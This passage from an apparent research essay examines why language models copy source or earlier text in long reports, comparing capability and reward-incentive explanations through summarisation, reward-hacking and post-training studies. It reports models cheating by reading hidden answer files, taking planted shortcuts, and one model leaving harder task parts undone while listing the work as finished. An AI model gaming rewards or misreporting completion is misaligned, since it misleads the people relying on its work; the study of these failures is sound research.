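After the plain requests, GPT-4o left out two of the five quantum topics and three of the eight alignment problems. The essays are the clearest sign of unused ability, because GPT-4o came within 12 words of the target length once it had the extra instruction.

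The study is far too small to show how common this is, with three prompts and five comparisons. The temperature changed along with the instruction, so their effects can't be separated. On the list of alignment problems, asking for more detail produced a slightly shorter answer. Ma and Liu suggest that training with human feedback taught the models to be brief, but they didn't compare models with different training. They also didn't measure copying, and a 1,000-word essay is much shorter than a forty-page report.

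Another of their experiments makes simple forgetting an unlikely cause. They gave the models twelve facts, then filled the conversation with irrelevant text. GPT-4o still recalled all twelve correctly after 140 turns, and DeepSeek after 200. A model that can do that has probably not forgotten a request a few lines long, although organising an answer with eight parts is harder than recalling a list.

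Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes much longer tasks. He mainly argues that models are getting better at making their output look good faster than they are getting better at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. He bases this on his experience using models, not on an experiment. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since overtaken, and he says he gives them unusually difficult tasks with little supervision.

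Greenblatt reports that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and then described the work as finished. The missing parts tended to be the harder ones, where an omission was less obvious. The final message often included a long list of what the model had done, sometimes with check marks. When he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it usually answered no immediately.

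He guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail. He says they may also stop early because of a length penalty or the risk of running out of room. Opus 4.5 often finished just before reaching the limit on how much text it could handle. Opus 4.6 could handle five times as much and left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which he attributes mostly to the extra room.

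Most of Greenblatt's examples involve code and research projects. He says only that models seem to "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, and he expects this to have partly separate causes. He doesn't say that they copy. His account makes it more plausible that habits from training affect long tasks, but using it to explain the copied sections of the flood report would still require showing that copying is one of those habits.

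### Objections

Graders can punish copying when it is easy to see. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a reward of zero to any answer that falls into a repetition loop, whatever else it contains, and some other rewards penalise copying too. A supporter of the incentive account can reply that such rules remove only word-for-word repetition, so training would favour more polished copying. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test. Supporters could explain any amount of copying by whether graders noticed it, so no result could count against the account without a separate measurement of what graders notice.

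The evidence about formatting is also weaker evidence about reuse than it may seem. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the content of each pair nearly the same, so their result shows that graders prefer a list to a sentence with the same facts. An original report can also have headings and lists, so a preference for structure would encourage copying only if the copied text were better structured than what the model would otherwise write, or if good structure made graders less likely to look for copying. The second possibility is plausible, but testing it would require giving graders original and copied reports with the same formatting, which these studies didn't do.

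What looks like "laziness" may also be a limit on ability. Ma and Liu cite work by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all of ten instructions only about 15% of the time. Small failure rates compound, as in the example of the hundred paragraphs, so a model that followed each instruction 90% of the time would follow all ten only about 35% of the time, even if it never cut corners. When Harada and colleagues asked the model to check and correct its answer, its success rate roughly doubled. This could mean that it had the ability all along, or that it needed a second attempt because it couldn't manage everything in one.

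Greenblatt accepts that for many of his examples it's unclear how much of the behaviour is due to training and how much to limited ability. When he asked, the models quickly admitted that they hadn't finished, which shows that they could recognise an omission when prompted. But recognising that a section is missing is much easier than writing it, and the parts they left out were often the hardest.

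## Predictions on which the two accounts differ

Either account could explain a copied report on flood defences. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to change the task or the training and see whether the copying changes too.

The table gives predictions for pure versions of the two accounts. In the pure capability account, reward plays no part in copying. In the pure incentive account, the model is fully able to write an original report. The last column covers the possibility that copying is a habit from pretraining. Each cell describes how much the model copies, unless otherwise noted.

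| What changes | Capability account | Incentive account | Pretraining habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task gets longer | Rises where the model's own writing starts to fail | Rises if graders skim late pages, otherwise steady | Rises, because there is more text to copy |
| Same length, more dependencies between sections | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| The user supplies an outline | Falls, most of all on tasks that need planning | Little change | Little change |
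| The grader checks originality during training | Persists, or gives way to incoherent, short or refused reports | Falls, and quality holds up | Falls, and quality holds up |
| A stronger model trains under the same reward | Falls | Persists, or gets harder to detect | Persists |
| An earlier checkpoint writes the report | As high as in the final model, or higher | Lower before preference training | Already high in the base model |
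| One model writes many drafts | Original, coherent drafts are absent or extremely rare | Some drafts are original and coherent | Some drafts are original and coherent |

Making the task longer is the easiest test to run and the least informative. Fang and colleagues came close to isolating length by keeping their arithmetic problems at 10 to 20 steps while the surrounding document grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. In one model, Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share of three-token runs that also occurred in the prompt rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. The longer document gave the model more irrelevant text to search and more text to copy, so any of the three explanations could account for the rise.

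Adding dependencies between sections while keeping the length fixed distinguishes the two accounts better, because it makes planning harder without giving the grader more to read. In an easy version of the flood report, the model could describe eight towns in eight separate sections. In a hard version, it would have to choose the height of a wall in the second section, calculate the wall's cost in the third, and compare that with the cost of moving residents away in the sixth. If copied text scores equally well in both versions, only the capability account clearly predicts more copying in the hard one.

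An outline can help a model plan, but it also signals that the user wants a long text. A researcher could separate these two effects by giving some models the same outline with its points in random order. The shuffled outline still shows how much text the user wants, but not how to arrange it.

The prediction about stronger models depends on why copying scores well. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that its source passages support. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that the model copies, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied sentences and of the model's own sentences that the passages support. The reward is then

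$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

In one dataset with human labels, the passages failed to support 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the models' own sentences. At those rates, raising the copied share from 25% to 75% adds about 0.05 to the reward. A stronger model whose own sentences are more reliable would gain less from copying, so it might copy less even if weaker models had learned to copy because it was rewarded. The table's prediction that copying persists therefore depends on graders liking copied text for some other reason.

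Checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training, can show when copying began. An increase during supervised fine-tuning would suggest that the example answers caused it, while an increase during preference training would suggest that the reward did. The base model again needs a prompt that makes the task clear.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two main explanations of how a pretraining habit could arise. One attributes repetition to repetitive training text, and the other to circuits inside the network that copy earlier text. The explanations overlap because the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether those circuits form. If the circuits work by matching wording, supplying the notes in another language should disrupt them, but a model that copies for some other reason could still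 translate the notes line by line.

### Results that fit both accounts

Copying that increases towards the end of a report could result from either inability or a learned incentive. The model may lose track of a long text, or graders may skim the last pages, in which case training would teach the model to copy there.

Repetition can also make further repetition more likely. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that rise sharply when a model falls into a loop and then stay high. Amplifying these patterns made ordinary responses more repetitive, and suppressing them made loop-prone responses less repetitive. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, saw something similar when models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a row. The models could cheat by reading a hidden file that contained the answer, and a model that cheated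 once almost always cheated again.

A single early instance of copying could therefore produce a report that gets steadily worse. Researchers could test this by having the model finish reports whose first four sections are already written, with original sections in some reports and copied sections in others. If the model copies much less after the original sections, its own earlier copying was part of the cause.

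More copying on harder tasks is also consistent with both accounts. Roth and colleagues made Wordle and two other puzzles harder in five steps without changing the ways to cheat, and most models cheated more as the difficulty rose. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges found that agents used them in 70.7% of cases with 100 rows of data but 47.9% with 100,000, and the paper suggests that more data made an honest solution easier to find. A learned tendency to take shortcuts may show up mostly when honest work is difficult. This weakens the test that adds dependencies between sections, unless researchers also vary the reward.

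The correlation between copying and poor work also does little to settle which account is right. In Fang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of problems correctly when less than 40% of the ten-token sequences in its working came from the prompt. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, so longer calculations don't explain it. But a model may start copying because it can't solve the problem, or it may fail to solve the problem because habitual copying leaves too little room for the solution.

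If a model copies just as much after "write this in your own words" is added to the prompt, it may be unable to comply, or training may have made copying too strong for the instruction to override. Prompts can fail to change a model's behavior even on easy questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave models instructions ranging from strongly introverted to strongly extraverted, and did the same for attitudes to risk. One Nemotron model followed the instructions on risk almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) but hardly responded to those on introversion (0.12). Both sets of questions were meant to be easy, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the difference.

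A prompt that works is much more informative. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) looked for solutions that rely on devices such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. None appeared in 300 ordinary outputs, but when the researchers asked for examples, three models supplied them 80% to 87% of the time, so the models clearly could produce them. However, an example of a lucky coincidence is far easier to write than a forty-page report, so success with a short request is weak evidence about long ones.

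Promising a model a reward in the prompt is a poor test of the incentive account, which concerns rewards that changed the model's parameters during training. *Artificial Effort* (2026) offered 23 models payment in the prompt and found that their average accuracy on a set of tasks was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% without it. To test the incentive account, researchers have to vary the reward during training.

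But if a model stops copying after the reward is changed in training, it may have been able to write original reports all along, or the training may have taught it how. Wang and colleagues show that the second possibility is realistic. After their single-step training, models could reliably solve 22.6% of the longer problems that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%.

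Repeated sampling from the starting model can help distinguish the two accounts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. As $k$ grows, the starting model should catch up if training only made existing successes more frequent, whereas the trained model should stay ahead if training added an ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, on one category of tasks that required tools, the starting model was slightly better with a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained model led by about 4 percentage points with 64 attempts. The paper takes this as evidence of new ability, though the lead is small.

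### Sampling a hundred drafts

The same approach works for reports. Suppose that 2% of a model's drafts of the flood report are both original and coherent, and a researcher asks for 100 drafts using the same prompt and temperature. By the earlier formula, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. The model can therefore write such a report, even though a single request will almost always produce a bad one. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 149 drafts.

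Small samples can mislead. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a report on adapting a language model, describes a repetition fault that appeared in two of ten samples from one model but in none of three. Three samples will miss a fault with a true rate of 20% about half the time. The paper recommends at least ten samples, which is reasonable for a fault that common. But if only 2% of drafts succeed, ten drafts will contain no success 82% of the time.

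The result also depends on what counts as coherent. A reader should check the whole draft, because a model can write fluent paragraphs that have nothing to do with one another. Later sections should use the earlier findings correctly, no section should repeat or contradict another, and the recommendation should follow from the evidence. The researchers should set this standard before they see any drafts, and confirm that competent human reports meet it. They also need to check the same draft for copying, because a draft succeeds only if it is both coherent and original.

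Suppose a model can never write an acceptable report, but a careful reader wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones. The reader then has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 drafts, so the model will probably appear able to write one. If a second reader with the same error rate checks every accepted draft, the chance falls to about 1%. This assumes that the readers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same language model.

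A successful draft shows that the model can write such a report, but it doesn't explain why the model rarely does. If each of the eight sections has an independent 61% chance of being good, about 2% of drafts will be good throughout. Most failed drafts will then contain several good sections, and the problem will look like accumulated error, as the capability account predicts. A model could also reach 2% by copying from the first paragraph in 98 of 100 drafts and writing the other two without copying. That pattern looks much more like a tendency to copy, whether it came from reward or from pretraining.

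It also helps to know whether the model copies in the same places each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For coding tasks, they recorded which of several tests each attempt passed, and a researcher could record which sections of each draft the model copied. Suppose two models each copy two of the eight sections per draft. If one always copies the third and fourth, all of its error is bias. If the other copies two sections at random, each section has a 25% chance of being copied, so variance makes up 75% of the error.

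Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, which would fit a learned incentive. But a model could also copy the third and fourth sections every time because they are too hard for it. Random lapses are easier to interpret because they show that no particular section is too hard for the model.

### Crossing planning demand with a penalty for reuse

Difficulty can bring out a learned shortcut, so the best experiment would vary both how much planning a report requires and whether training penalizes reused text. Researchers would train several copies of one model on the same mixture of reports, but only half the copies would lose reward for reusing text. Each copy would then write reports on new subjects, some with eight independent sections and some with eight sections that depend on one another. Every report would have the same target length, equally long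 notes and the same number of required facts.

The percentages in this table are invented. They show the share of reports that mostly copy existing text under three possible outcomes.

| Invented outcome | Low demand, no penalty | Low demand, penalty | High demand, no penalty | High demand, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10% | 8% | 60% | 55% |
| Incentive | 60% | 10% | 62% | 12% |
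| Interaction | 12% | 8% | 70% | 25% |

If models copy because of inability, copying should depend almost entirely on how much planning a report requires. The penalty for copying should make little difference, presumably because the model's own attempts at the harder reports score lower than copied reports do even after the penalty.

If the incentive account is correct, the penalty should remove most of the copying in both easy and hard reports. Before the penalty, the model should have copied about as often in easy reports as in hard ones, which would mean that difficulty was not the reason. A pretraining habit that the penalty trained away would produce the same pattern, so the researchers would also need to measure how often the starting model copies.

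In the interaction outcome, the penalty lowers copying by 4 percentage points when demand is low and by 45 when it is high. Neither account alone fits this result. It could be because the reward favours copying mainly where new writing is likely to fail, as in the earlier example with true and false sentences.

Copying rates alone can't distinguish the two accounts, because under a heavy enough penalty any model can stop copying by writing nonsense or nothing. After Pham and colleagues added a copy penalty, one of their models declined most questions. The researchers should therefore also report how many texts are complete, coherent and informative. If copying falls from 62% to 12% but most of the new reports are empty or incoherent, the result supports the capability account, even though the copying rate matches the incentive row.

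The size of the penalty also matters. Pham and colleagues set theirs equal to the gap $s_c-s_a$, measured on the model's own samples, so that on average a copied sentence would earn no more than a new one. The same method could work for reports if the gap were measured in overall quality instead of support from the passages. The penalty must also cover reworded text, such as the lightly altered repeats that Wu and colleagues still found after penalising repetition.

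If the grader checks whether the sections fit together, copied notes will score worse in the high-demand reports, and the two kinds of report will no longer offer the same incentive to copy. Before training, the researchers could have the grader score some copied and some original reports of each kind. If the advantage of copying differs between the two kinds, they need to adjust the tasks or the reward.

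With 100 reports in each cell, sampling error would be small compared with the differences in the table. In the interaction row, the two effects of the penalty differ by 41 points, with a standard error of about 8. But two training runs with the same reward can produce different models, so each condition needs several runs.

### Published designs of this kind

The closest published design outside writing is *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks in standard and hard versions. Both versions offered the same shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers. Successful runs without shortcuts took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard version.

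Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows how often each took a shortcut.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 | 6.5 |
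| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Difficulty and post-training both seem to matter. Whether they interact depends on how the increase is measured, because R1-Zero had the larger increase in percentage points but DeepSeek-V3 had the larger proportional one. Researchers running the writing experiment should choose a measure before they see the results.

Thaman notes that the two models differ in their whole post-training pipeline, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward. The hard tasks also had tighter time and memory limits and more decoys, so planning was not the only added difficulty.

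Pham and colleagues controlled how their models were trained, which this comparison does not. They trained the same four starting models with and without a copy penalty and measured copying directly. However, they didn't vary planning demand, and the starting models' answers averaged only about 50 to 100 words. The two studies cover different halves of the crossed experiment, and neither tests reports long enough to need much planning.

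## Summarisers that learned to copy: a case where both accounts apply

A 2019 OpenAI experiment is one of the best-documented cases of preference training teaching a model to copy. Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a base model with 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which includes the writers' own short summaries, and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which includes the highlights published with them.

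GPT-2 received up to 500 tokens of a post or article and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. Labelers picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers collected up to 60,000 such choices for each dataset. Some earlier summarising programs had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source, but GPT-2 did not, so any copying had to come from its training.

One version of the model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Another version went through supervised fine-tuning on the human-written summaries before reinforcement learning, and it copied whole sentences 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail.

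The table shows how often a summary began with the same three words as its source, a cruder measure of copying that is available at every stage of training. It also shows how many of 30 summaries the researchers themselves judged accurate, meaning that the source supported everything in them.

| Summaries written by | Same first three words, TL;DR | Same first three words, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
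|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT only | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 0.6% | 5.1% | not checked | not checked |

Samples of 30 leave the exact rates uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 26 against 11. The SFT models did paraphrase, but they often swapped names or merged several sentences into one that was false.

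The copier was selective. When a news article began with a label such as "Winner:", it used the first three words only 1.4% of the time. The base model also skipped these openings, so the copier may not have learned to skip them from the labelers.

Labelers preferred the copier's summaries to those of the model that had SFT first, by 80% to 20% on TL;DR and 74% to 26% on CNN/Daily Mail. They also preferred the copier's summaries to the human-written ones, 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail. But the copier lost to a program that took the first three sentences of the source, by 45% to 55% on TL;DR and 40% to 60% on CNN/Daily Mail.

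### Two explanations for the copying

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Their instructions called a summary bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, and didn't mention copying. The base model occasionally copied a sentence, and the copied sentence was true, so the reward made such summaries more frequent.

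This explains why the copier beat the other models, whose summaries were often false. According to the researchers, it doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Their second explanation is that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do, and treated it as a sign of accuracy.

This was hard to stop because labels fed into training as they arrived. By the time the quality checks identified a poor worker, some of that person's choices might already have shaped the reward model. Labelers may also have shared a standard that the researchers didn't. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two labelers 46% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. These figures come from the paper's appendix and have margins of error several points wide. The main text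 gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labelers.

Labelers may also have preferred copied news sentences because those sentences were good summaries. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the summarising work at OpenAI with better-trained labelers (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020), who also rated the first three sentences of a news article above the human-written highlights, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale.

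The researchers looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the copied sentences scored at least three points higher than the highlights. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writer assumed readers could see the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A careful labeler could reasonably have preferred the copied sentences.

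That defence is weaker for the Reddit posts. In 2019, labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to its writer's own summary 97% of the time, but simple copying did poorly on TL;DR with the 2020 labelers. This difference is the best evidence that the 2019 labelers were taking a shortcut. It isn't conclusive, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out many of the worst human-written summaries, which would have made copying look worse.

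Neither reading explains why the model that had SFT first copied so much less. Better paraphrasing is unlikely to be the main reason on TL;DR, where SFT had raised accuracy only from 6 to 8 summaries out of 30. A more likely reason is that SFT had made wholly copied sentences rare. Under the policy formula given earlier, reward multiplies the starting model's odds. If training multiplies the odds of a copied sentence by 50, a model that starts at 5% ends at 72%, and one that starts at 0.1% ends at 5%. These starting rates are invented, but they show that the same preference for copying can produce very different models.

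The copying in 2019 depended on both weak paraphrasing and a reward that didn't penalise copying. If GPT-2 could have rephrased a post accurately, a labeler who cared about the truth would have had little reason to prefer copied sentences. Copying would also have lost its advantage if the labelers had marked it down, but the alternative was a model whose TL;DR summaries were wrong about two times in three. Changing only the instructions would probably have made the summaries more original but more often false.

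### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues knew about the copying and changed several things at once.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Base model or SFT model | SFT model only |
| Collection of labels | Continuous, during training | In large batches |
| Contact with labelers | Instructions and about 100 examples, passed on by a contractor | Paid training, regular feedback and a shared chat room |
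| Training texts | TL;DR and CNN/Daily Mail | TL;DR only, filtered for quality |
| Longest summary | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |

They also had labelers write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post. This brought out ambiguities that a labeler who already knew the story might have missed. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Each comparison was a choice between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

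To check whether labelers still rewarded copying, the researchers tested a simple rule that picks, from two summaries by the same model, the one that shares more word pairs with the post in the same order. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the rule agreed with labelers 56.4% of the time before preference training and 52.7% afterwards, compared with 50% for a random choice. The reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% and 62.3% of the time.

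Even the labelers' small preference for copying may not have been laziness, since summaries that copied more may simply have contained fewer mistakes. On summaries by the smaller model after SFT, the rule agreed with the researchers' own choices slightly more often (62.3%) than with the labelers' (58.0%), though the difference is about as large as the margin of error. The test is also limited because most comparisons probably didn't include the wholly copied summaries that had done so well in 2019. Summaries from these models shared only about half their word pairs with the post on average.

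Preference training raised the share of word pairs in common with the post from 49.0% to 53.3% in the smaller model, but lowered it from 48.9% to 46.0% in the larger one. When the models summarised news articles, the share rose from 59.5% to 64.8% in the smaller model and fell from 56.9% to 51.2% in the larger. This is what one would expect if the reward favoured copying only while a model's own wording was unreliable. But the differences are small and come from one final model of each size, so they could be due to chance variation between training runs.

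Starting from an SFT model is the best-supported explanation for the drop in copying, because it had already reduced copying in 2019, with the old labelers and the smaller model. The 2020 models also produced summaries that people liked, which the 2019 model had not. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger model did better still. Larger models, better labels and cleaner data could each have contributed to that improvement. Isolating the effect of the labels would require using the 2020 labelers to train a 6.7-billion-parameter base model directly with reinforcement learning, and Stiennon and colleagues didn't do this.

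### Copying for accuracy in newer models

In a more recent experiment, a model learned to copy in a similar way without human labelers. Pham and colleagues rewarded models for the share of sentences in their answers that the source passages supported. After this training, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's words inside copied passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share containing the correct short answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

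A program did the scoring, so hurried labelers can't have caused the copying. The cause that Ziegler and colleagues proposed first is therefore enough by itself to make a model copy, even a model stronger than GPT-2. Most of what Qwen3.5-9B wrote was already supported before training, but the sentences it wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, and that difference was enough for it to learn to copy.

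The trade-off also appears without further training. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that nudges a Llama model towards word pairs from the source as it writes. The summaries became more faithful and contained fewer new phrases.

### How much current models copy when they summarise

Recent models copy far less in ordinary summaries than the 2019 copier did, though still somewhat more than people do. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models write very short summaries of 35,621 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. Between 87.9% and 92.9% of the models' three-word runs were new, compared with 95.1% in researchers' summaries. For two-word runs, the figures were 73.8% to 81.6% for the models and 86.3% for the researchers.

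Some of this gap may come from the human baseline. The researchers wrote their summaries as notes in the bibliographies of review articles, so they could draw on the whole paper and related work in the field, while the models were given only the abstract. Most of the models' summaries were also longer than requested.

News summaries show a similarly small gap between models and human writers. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) applied the coverage and density measures from *Newsroom* to summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. Summaries by nine large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an average density of 2.70, compared with 2.07 for human writers. Coverage was almost the same, at 0.83 for the models and 0.81 for the human writers.

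They also trained small models on the large models' summaries, using several methods to rank the summaries from best to worst. All the small models copied much more than the large models had. Their density was 5.97 when a language model did the ranking and 16.34 when the ranking used ROUGE, a measure of shared wording with a reference summary. The training summaries were the same in both cases, so the ranking method greatly affected how much the small models copied. But even the lowest density was more than twice that of the large models, which may mean that small models fall back on the source when they can't rephrase it well.

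In medicine, *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) tested models that are now old and likewise found that the open ones, particularly Mistral, tended to copy clinical notes, while GPT-3 and Gemini tended to reword them.

Readers' preferences have changed as well. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. Depending on the model, annotators ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time, almost the reverse of the 2019 result. They rated the human summaries more informative and faithful, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The two studies used different texts and grading procedures, so the reversal doesn't mean models have got worse.

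Liu and colleagues found that models followed the source's order more closely than people did and condensed it less, though they didn't report word-for-word copying. A summary can be entirely in new words and still take its structure from the source, as the third section of the flood report does.

### Why short summaries say little about long reports

A 75-token summary is about 55 words, or two or three sentences. It needs hardly any planning, and three true sentences from the same article will usually make sense together. GPT-2's paraphrases failed because they got facts wrong, which isn't evidence about whether a model can keep track of an argument over forty pages, the ability that models lack according to the capability account. The experiment also provides little evidence about models copying their own earlier sections, since a summary has none. Ziegler and colleagues found very little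 repetition within the summaries.

Grading a short summary also differs greatly from grading a long report. A labeler could read a 500-token post in under two minutes and see immediately that a summary was copied from it. In Ziegler and colleagues' second interpretation, labelers favored copying because they noticed it and took it as a good sign. In the incentive account of long reports, by contrast, copying survives because graders don't notice it.

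No one had asked the 2019 models for new wording either. A summary is supposed to take its content from the source, and many readers would be happy with three well-chosen sentences copied from it, but someone who asks for an original report has ruled out copying.

As in the earlier example with true and false sentences, the incentive to copy for accuracy could well be stronger in long reports. A model can also avoid errors by writing less, as Qwen3.5-9B did when it cut its answers to 14 words, but it can't do that if its reward requires forty pages.

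## Do post-trained models copy more than base models?

In the 2019 summarising experiment, reinforcement learning made a model copy more from its prompt. It is less clear whether post-training also makes models reuse more of their training data. One study found that post-trained models wrote less original prose than their base models, but two others found the reverse.

Post-training can't explain copying that a base model already does, but if it adds an incentive to copy, copying should increase. Comparing only the base and finished models can hide that increase, because some stages of post-training may reduce copying while others raise it. Suppose a base model copies in 20% of its reports, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cuts this to 5%, and preference training then raises it to 12%. The finished model copies less than the base model, even though preference training more than doubled the copying.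 To find an incentive, researchers need to test the model after each stage.

Researchers also need to check whether the base model stayed on topic. Output that drifts from flood defences to a recipe and then to a list of links may share few long phrases with any existing text, so an overlap measure would score it as highly original.

### Three comparisons that disagree

The evidence that post-training reduces originality comes from Lu and colleagues. They gave base and post-trained versions of GPT-3, LLaMA 2 and OLMo the first sentence of a human-written novel extract and had them write a few more paragraphs. They scored the results with the Creativity Index, which is higher when less of a text can be assembled from existing passages. On average, the post-trained models scored 30.1% lower than the base models.

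When the index also counted passages that were close in meaning, the gap shrank to 8.9%. So much of the base models' advantage was in their wording, and their content was often close to something already on the web. Lu and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the models a style that people like, which made their phrasing less varied. They attribute the drop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they compared post-trained models with base models, so SFT could have caused some or all of it. They also didn't rate the quality of the texts.

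*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured quality as well as copying. It compared the base model OLMo-7B with OLMo-7B-Instruct, which had gone through SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each model received 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry on request, and solving a practical problem with household objects. The researchers calculated the share of 5-grams in the answers that did not occur in the models' training data. GPT-4o scored the quality of each answer, and the researchers rescaled these scores to a range of 0 to 1.

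| Task | New 5-grams, base | New 5-grams, post-trained | Quality, base | Quality, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's story | 37.4% | 42.2% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Line of poetry | 41.3% | 70.5% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Practical problem | 52.0% | 55.9% | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The post-trained model did better on both measures in all three tasks, but most of the differences in originality are small. The one large difference comes from single lines of verse. A ten-word line contains only six 5-grams, so changing one word in the middle can make most of them new.

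Chen and colleagues also found less reuse after post-training. They developed ParaPO, a training method meant to reduce verbatim reproduction, and tested three models before applying it: the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the same model after the SFT stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, and the model after the full recipe, which adds DPO and reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of each model's creative writing overlapped with the Pile, a large public text collection, measured in 11-grams.

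| Task | Base model | After SFT | After the full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 17.3% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| Poems | 12.4% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Speeches | 22.3% | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Average | 17.3% | 16.7% | 8.7% |

The paper's summary table gives the average after SFT as 15.0%, which doesn't match its figures for the three tasks. Whichever is right, SFT made a modest difference, and the later stages cut the overlap by more than 40%. The incentive account predicts that overlap would rise during DPO and reinforcement learning, since those are the stages that reward some answers over others. The comparison doesn't separate the two stages, so it can't show which one reduced the overlap.

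Post-training made the model less likely to recite existing text when writing a story or a poem, but left it about as able to recite on request. When Chen and colleagues asked for the openings of well-known books and for poems by title, the answer was close to the original 26.5% of the time for the base model, 30.0% after SFT and 28.0% after the full post-training recipe.

They also tested whether the models, given the beginning of an existing passage, would continue it nearly word for word. For web pages, the rate fell from 33.4% in the base model to 22.1% after SFT and 19.9% after the full recipe. For books, it fell from about 16% to 1.8% and then 1.2%. In this test, SFT accounted for most of both drops. However, part of each drop may come from post-trained models responding to the fragment instead of continuing it.

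### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Lu and colleagues because Lu's team searched a general collection of web pages instead of the models' own training data. This can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues also searched an outside corpus and found less overlap after post-training.

Using an outside corpus could still make post-trained models look more original than they are. The Pile dates from 2020, so it lacks the example answers that Tülu 3 learned from, and a sentence copied from one of those answers would usually count as new. But the same problem should have helped the post-trained models that Lu and colleagues tested, and those models did worse. Padmakumar and colleagues included post-training data in their search, and their post-trained model still did better.

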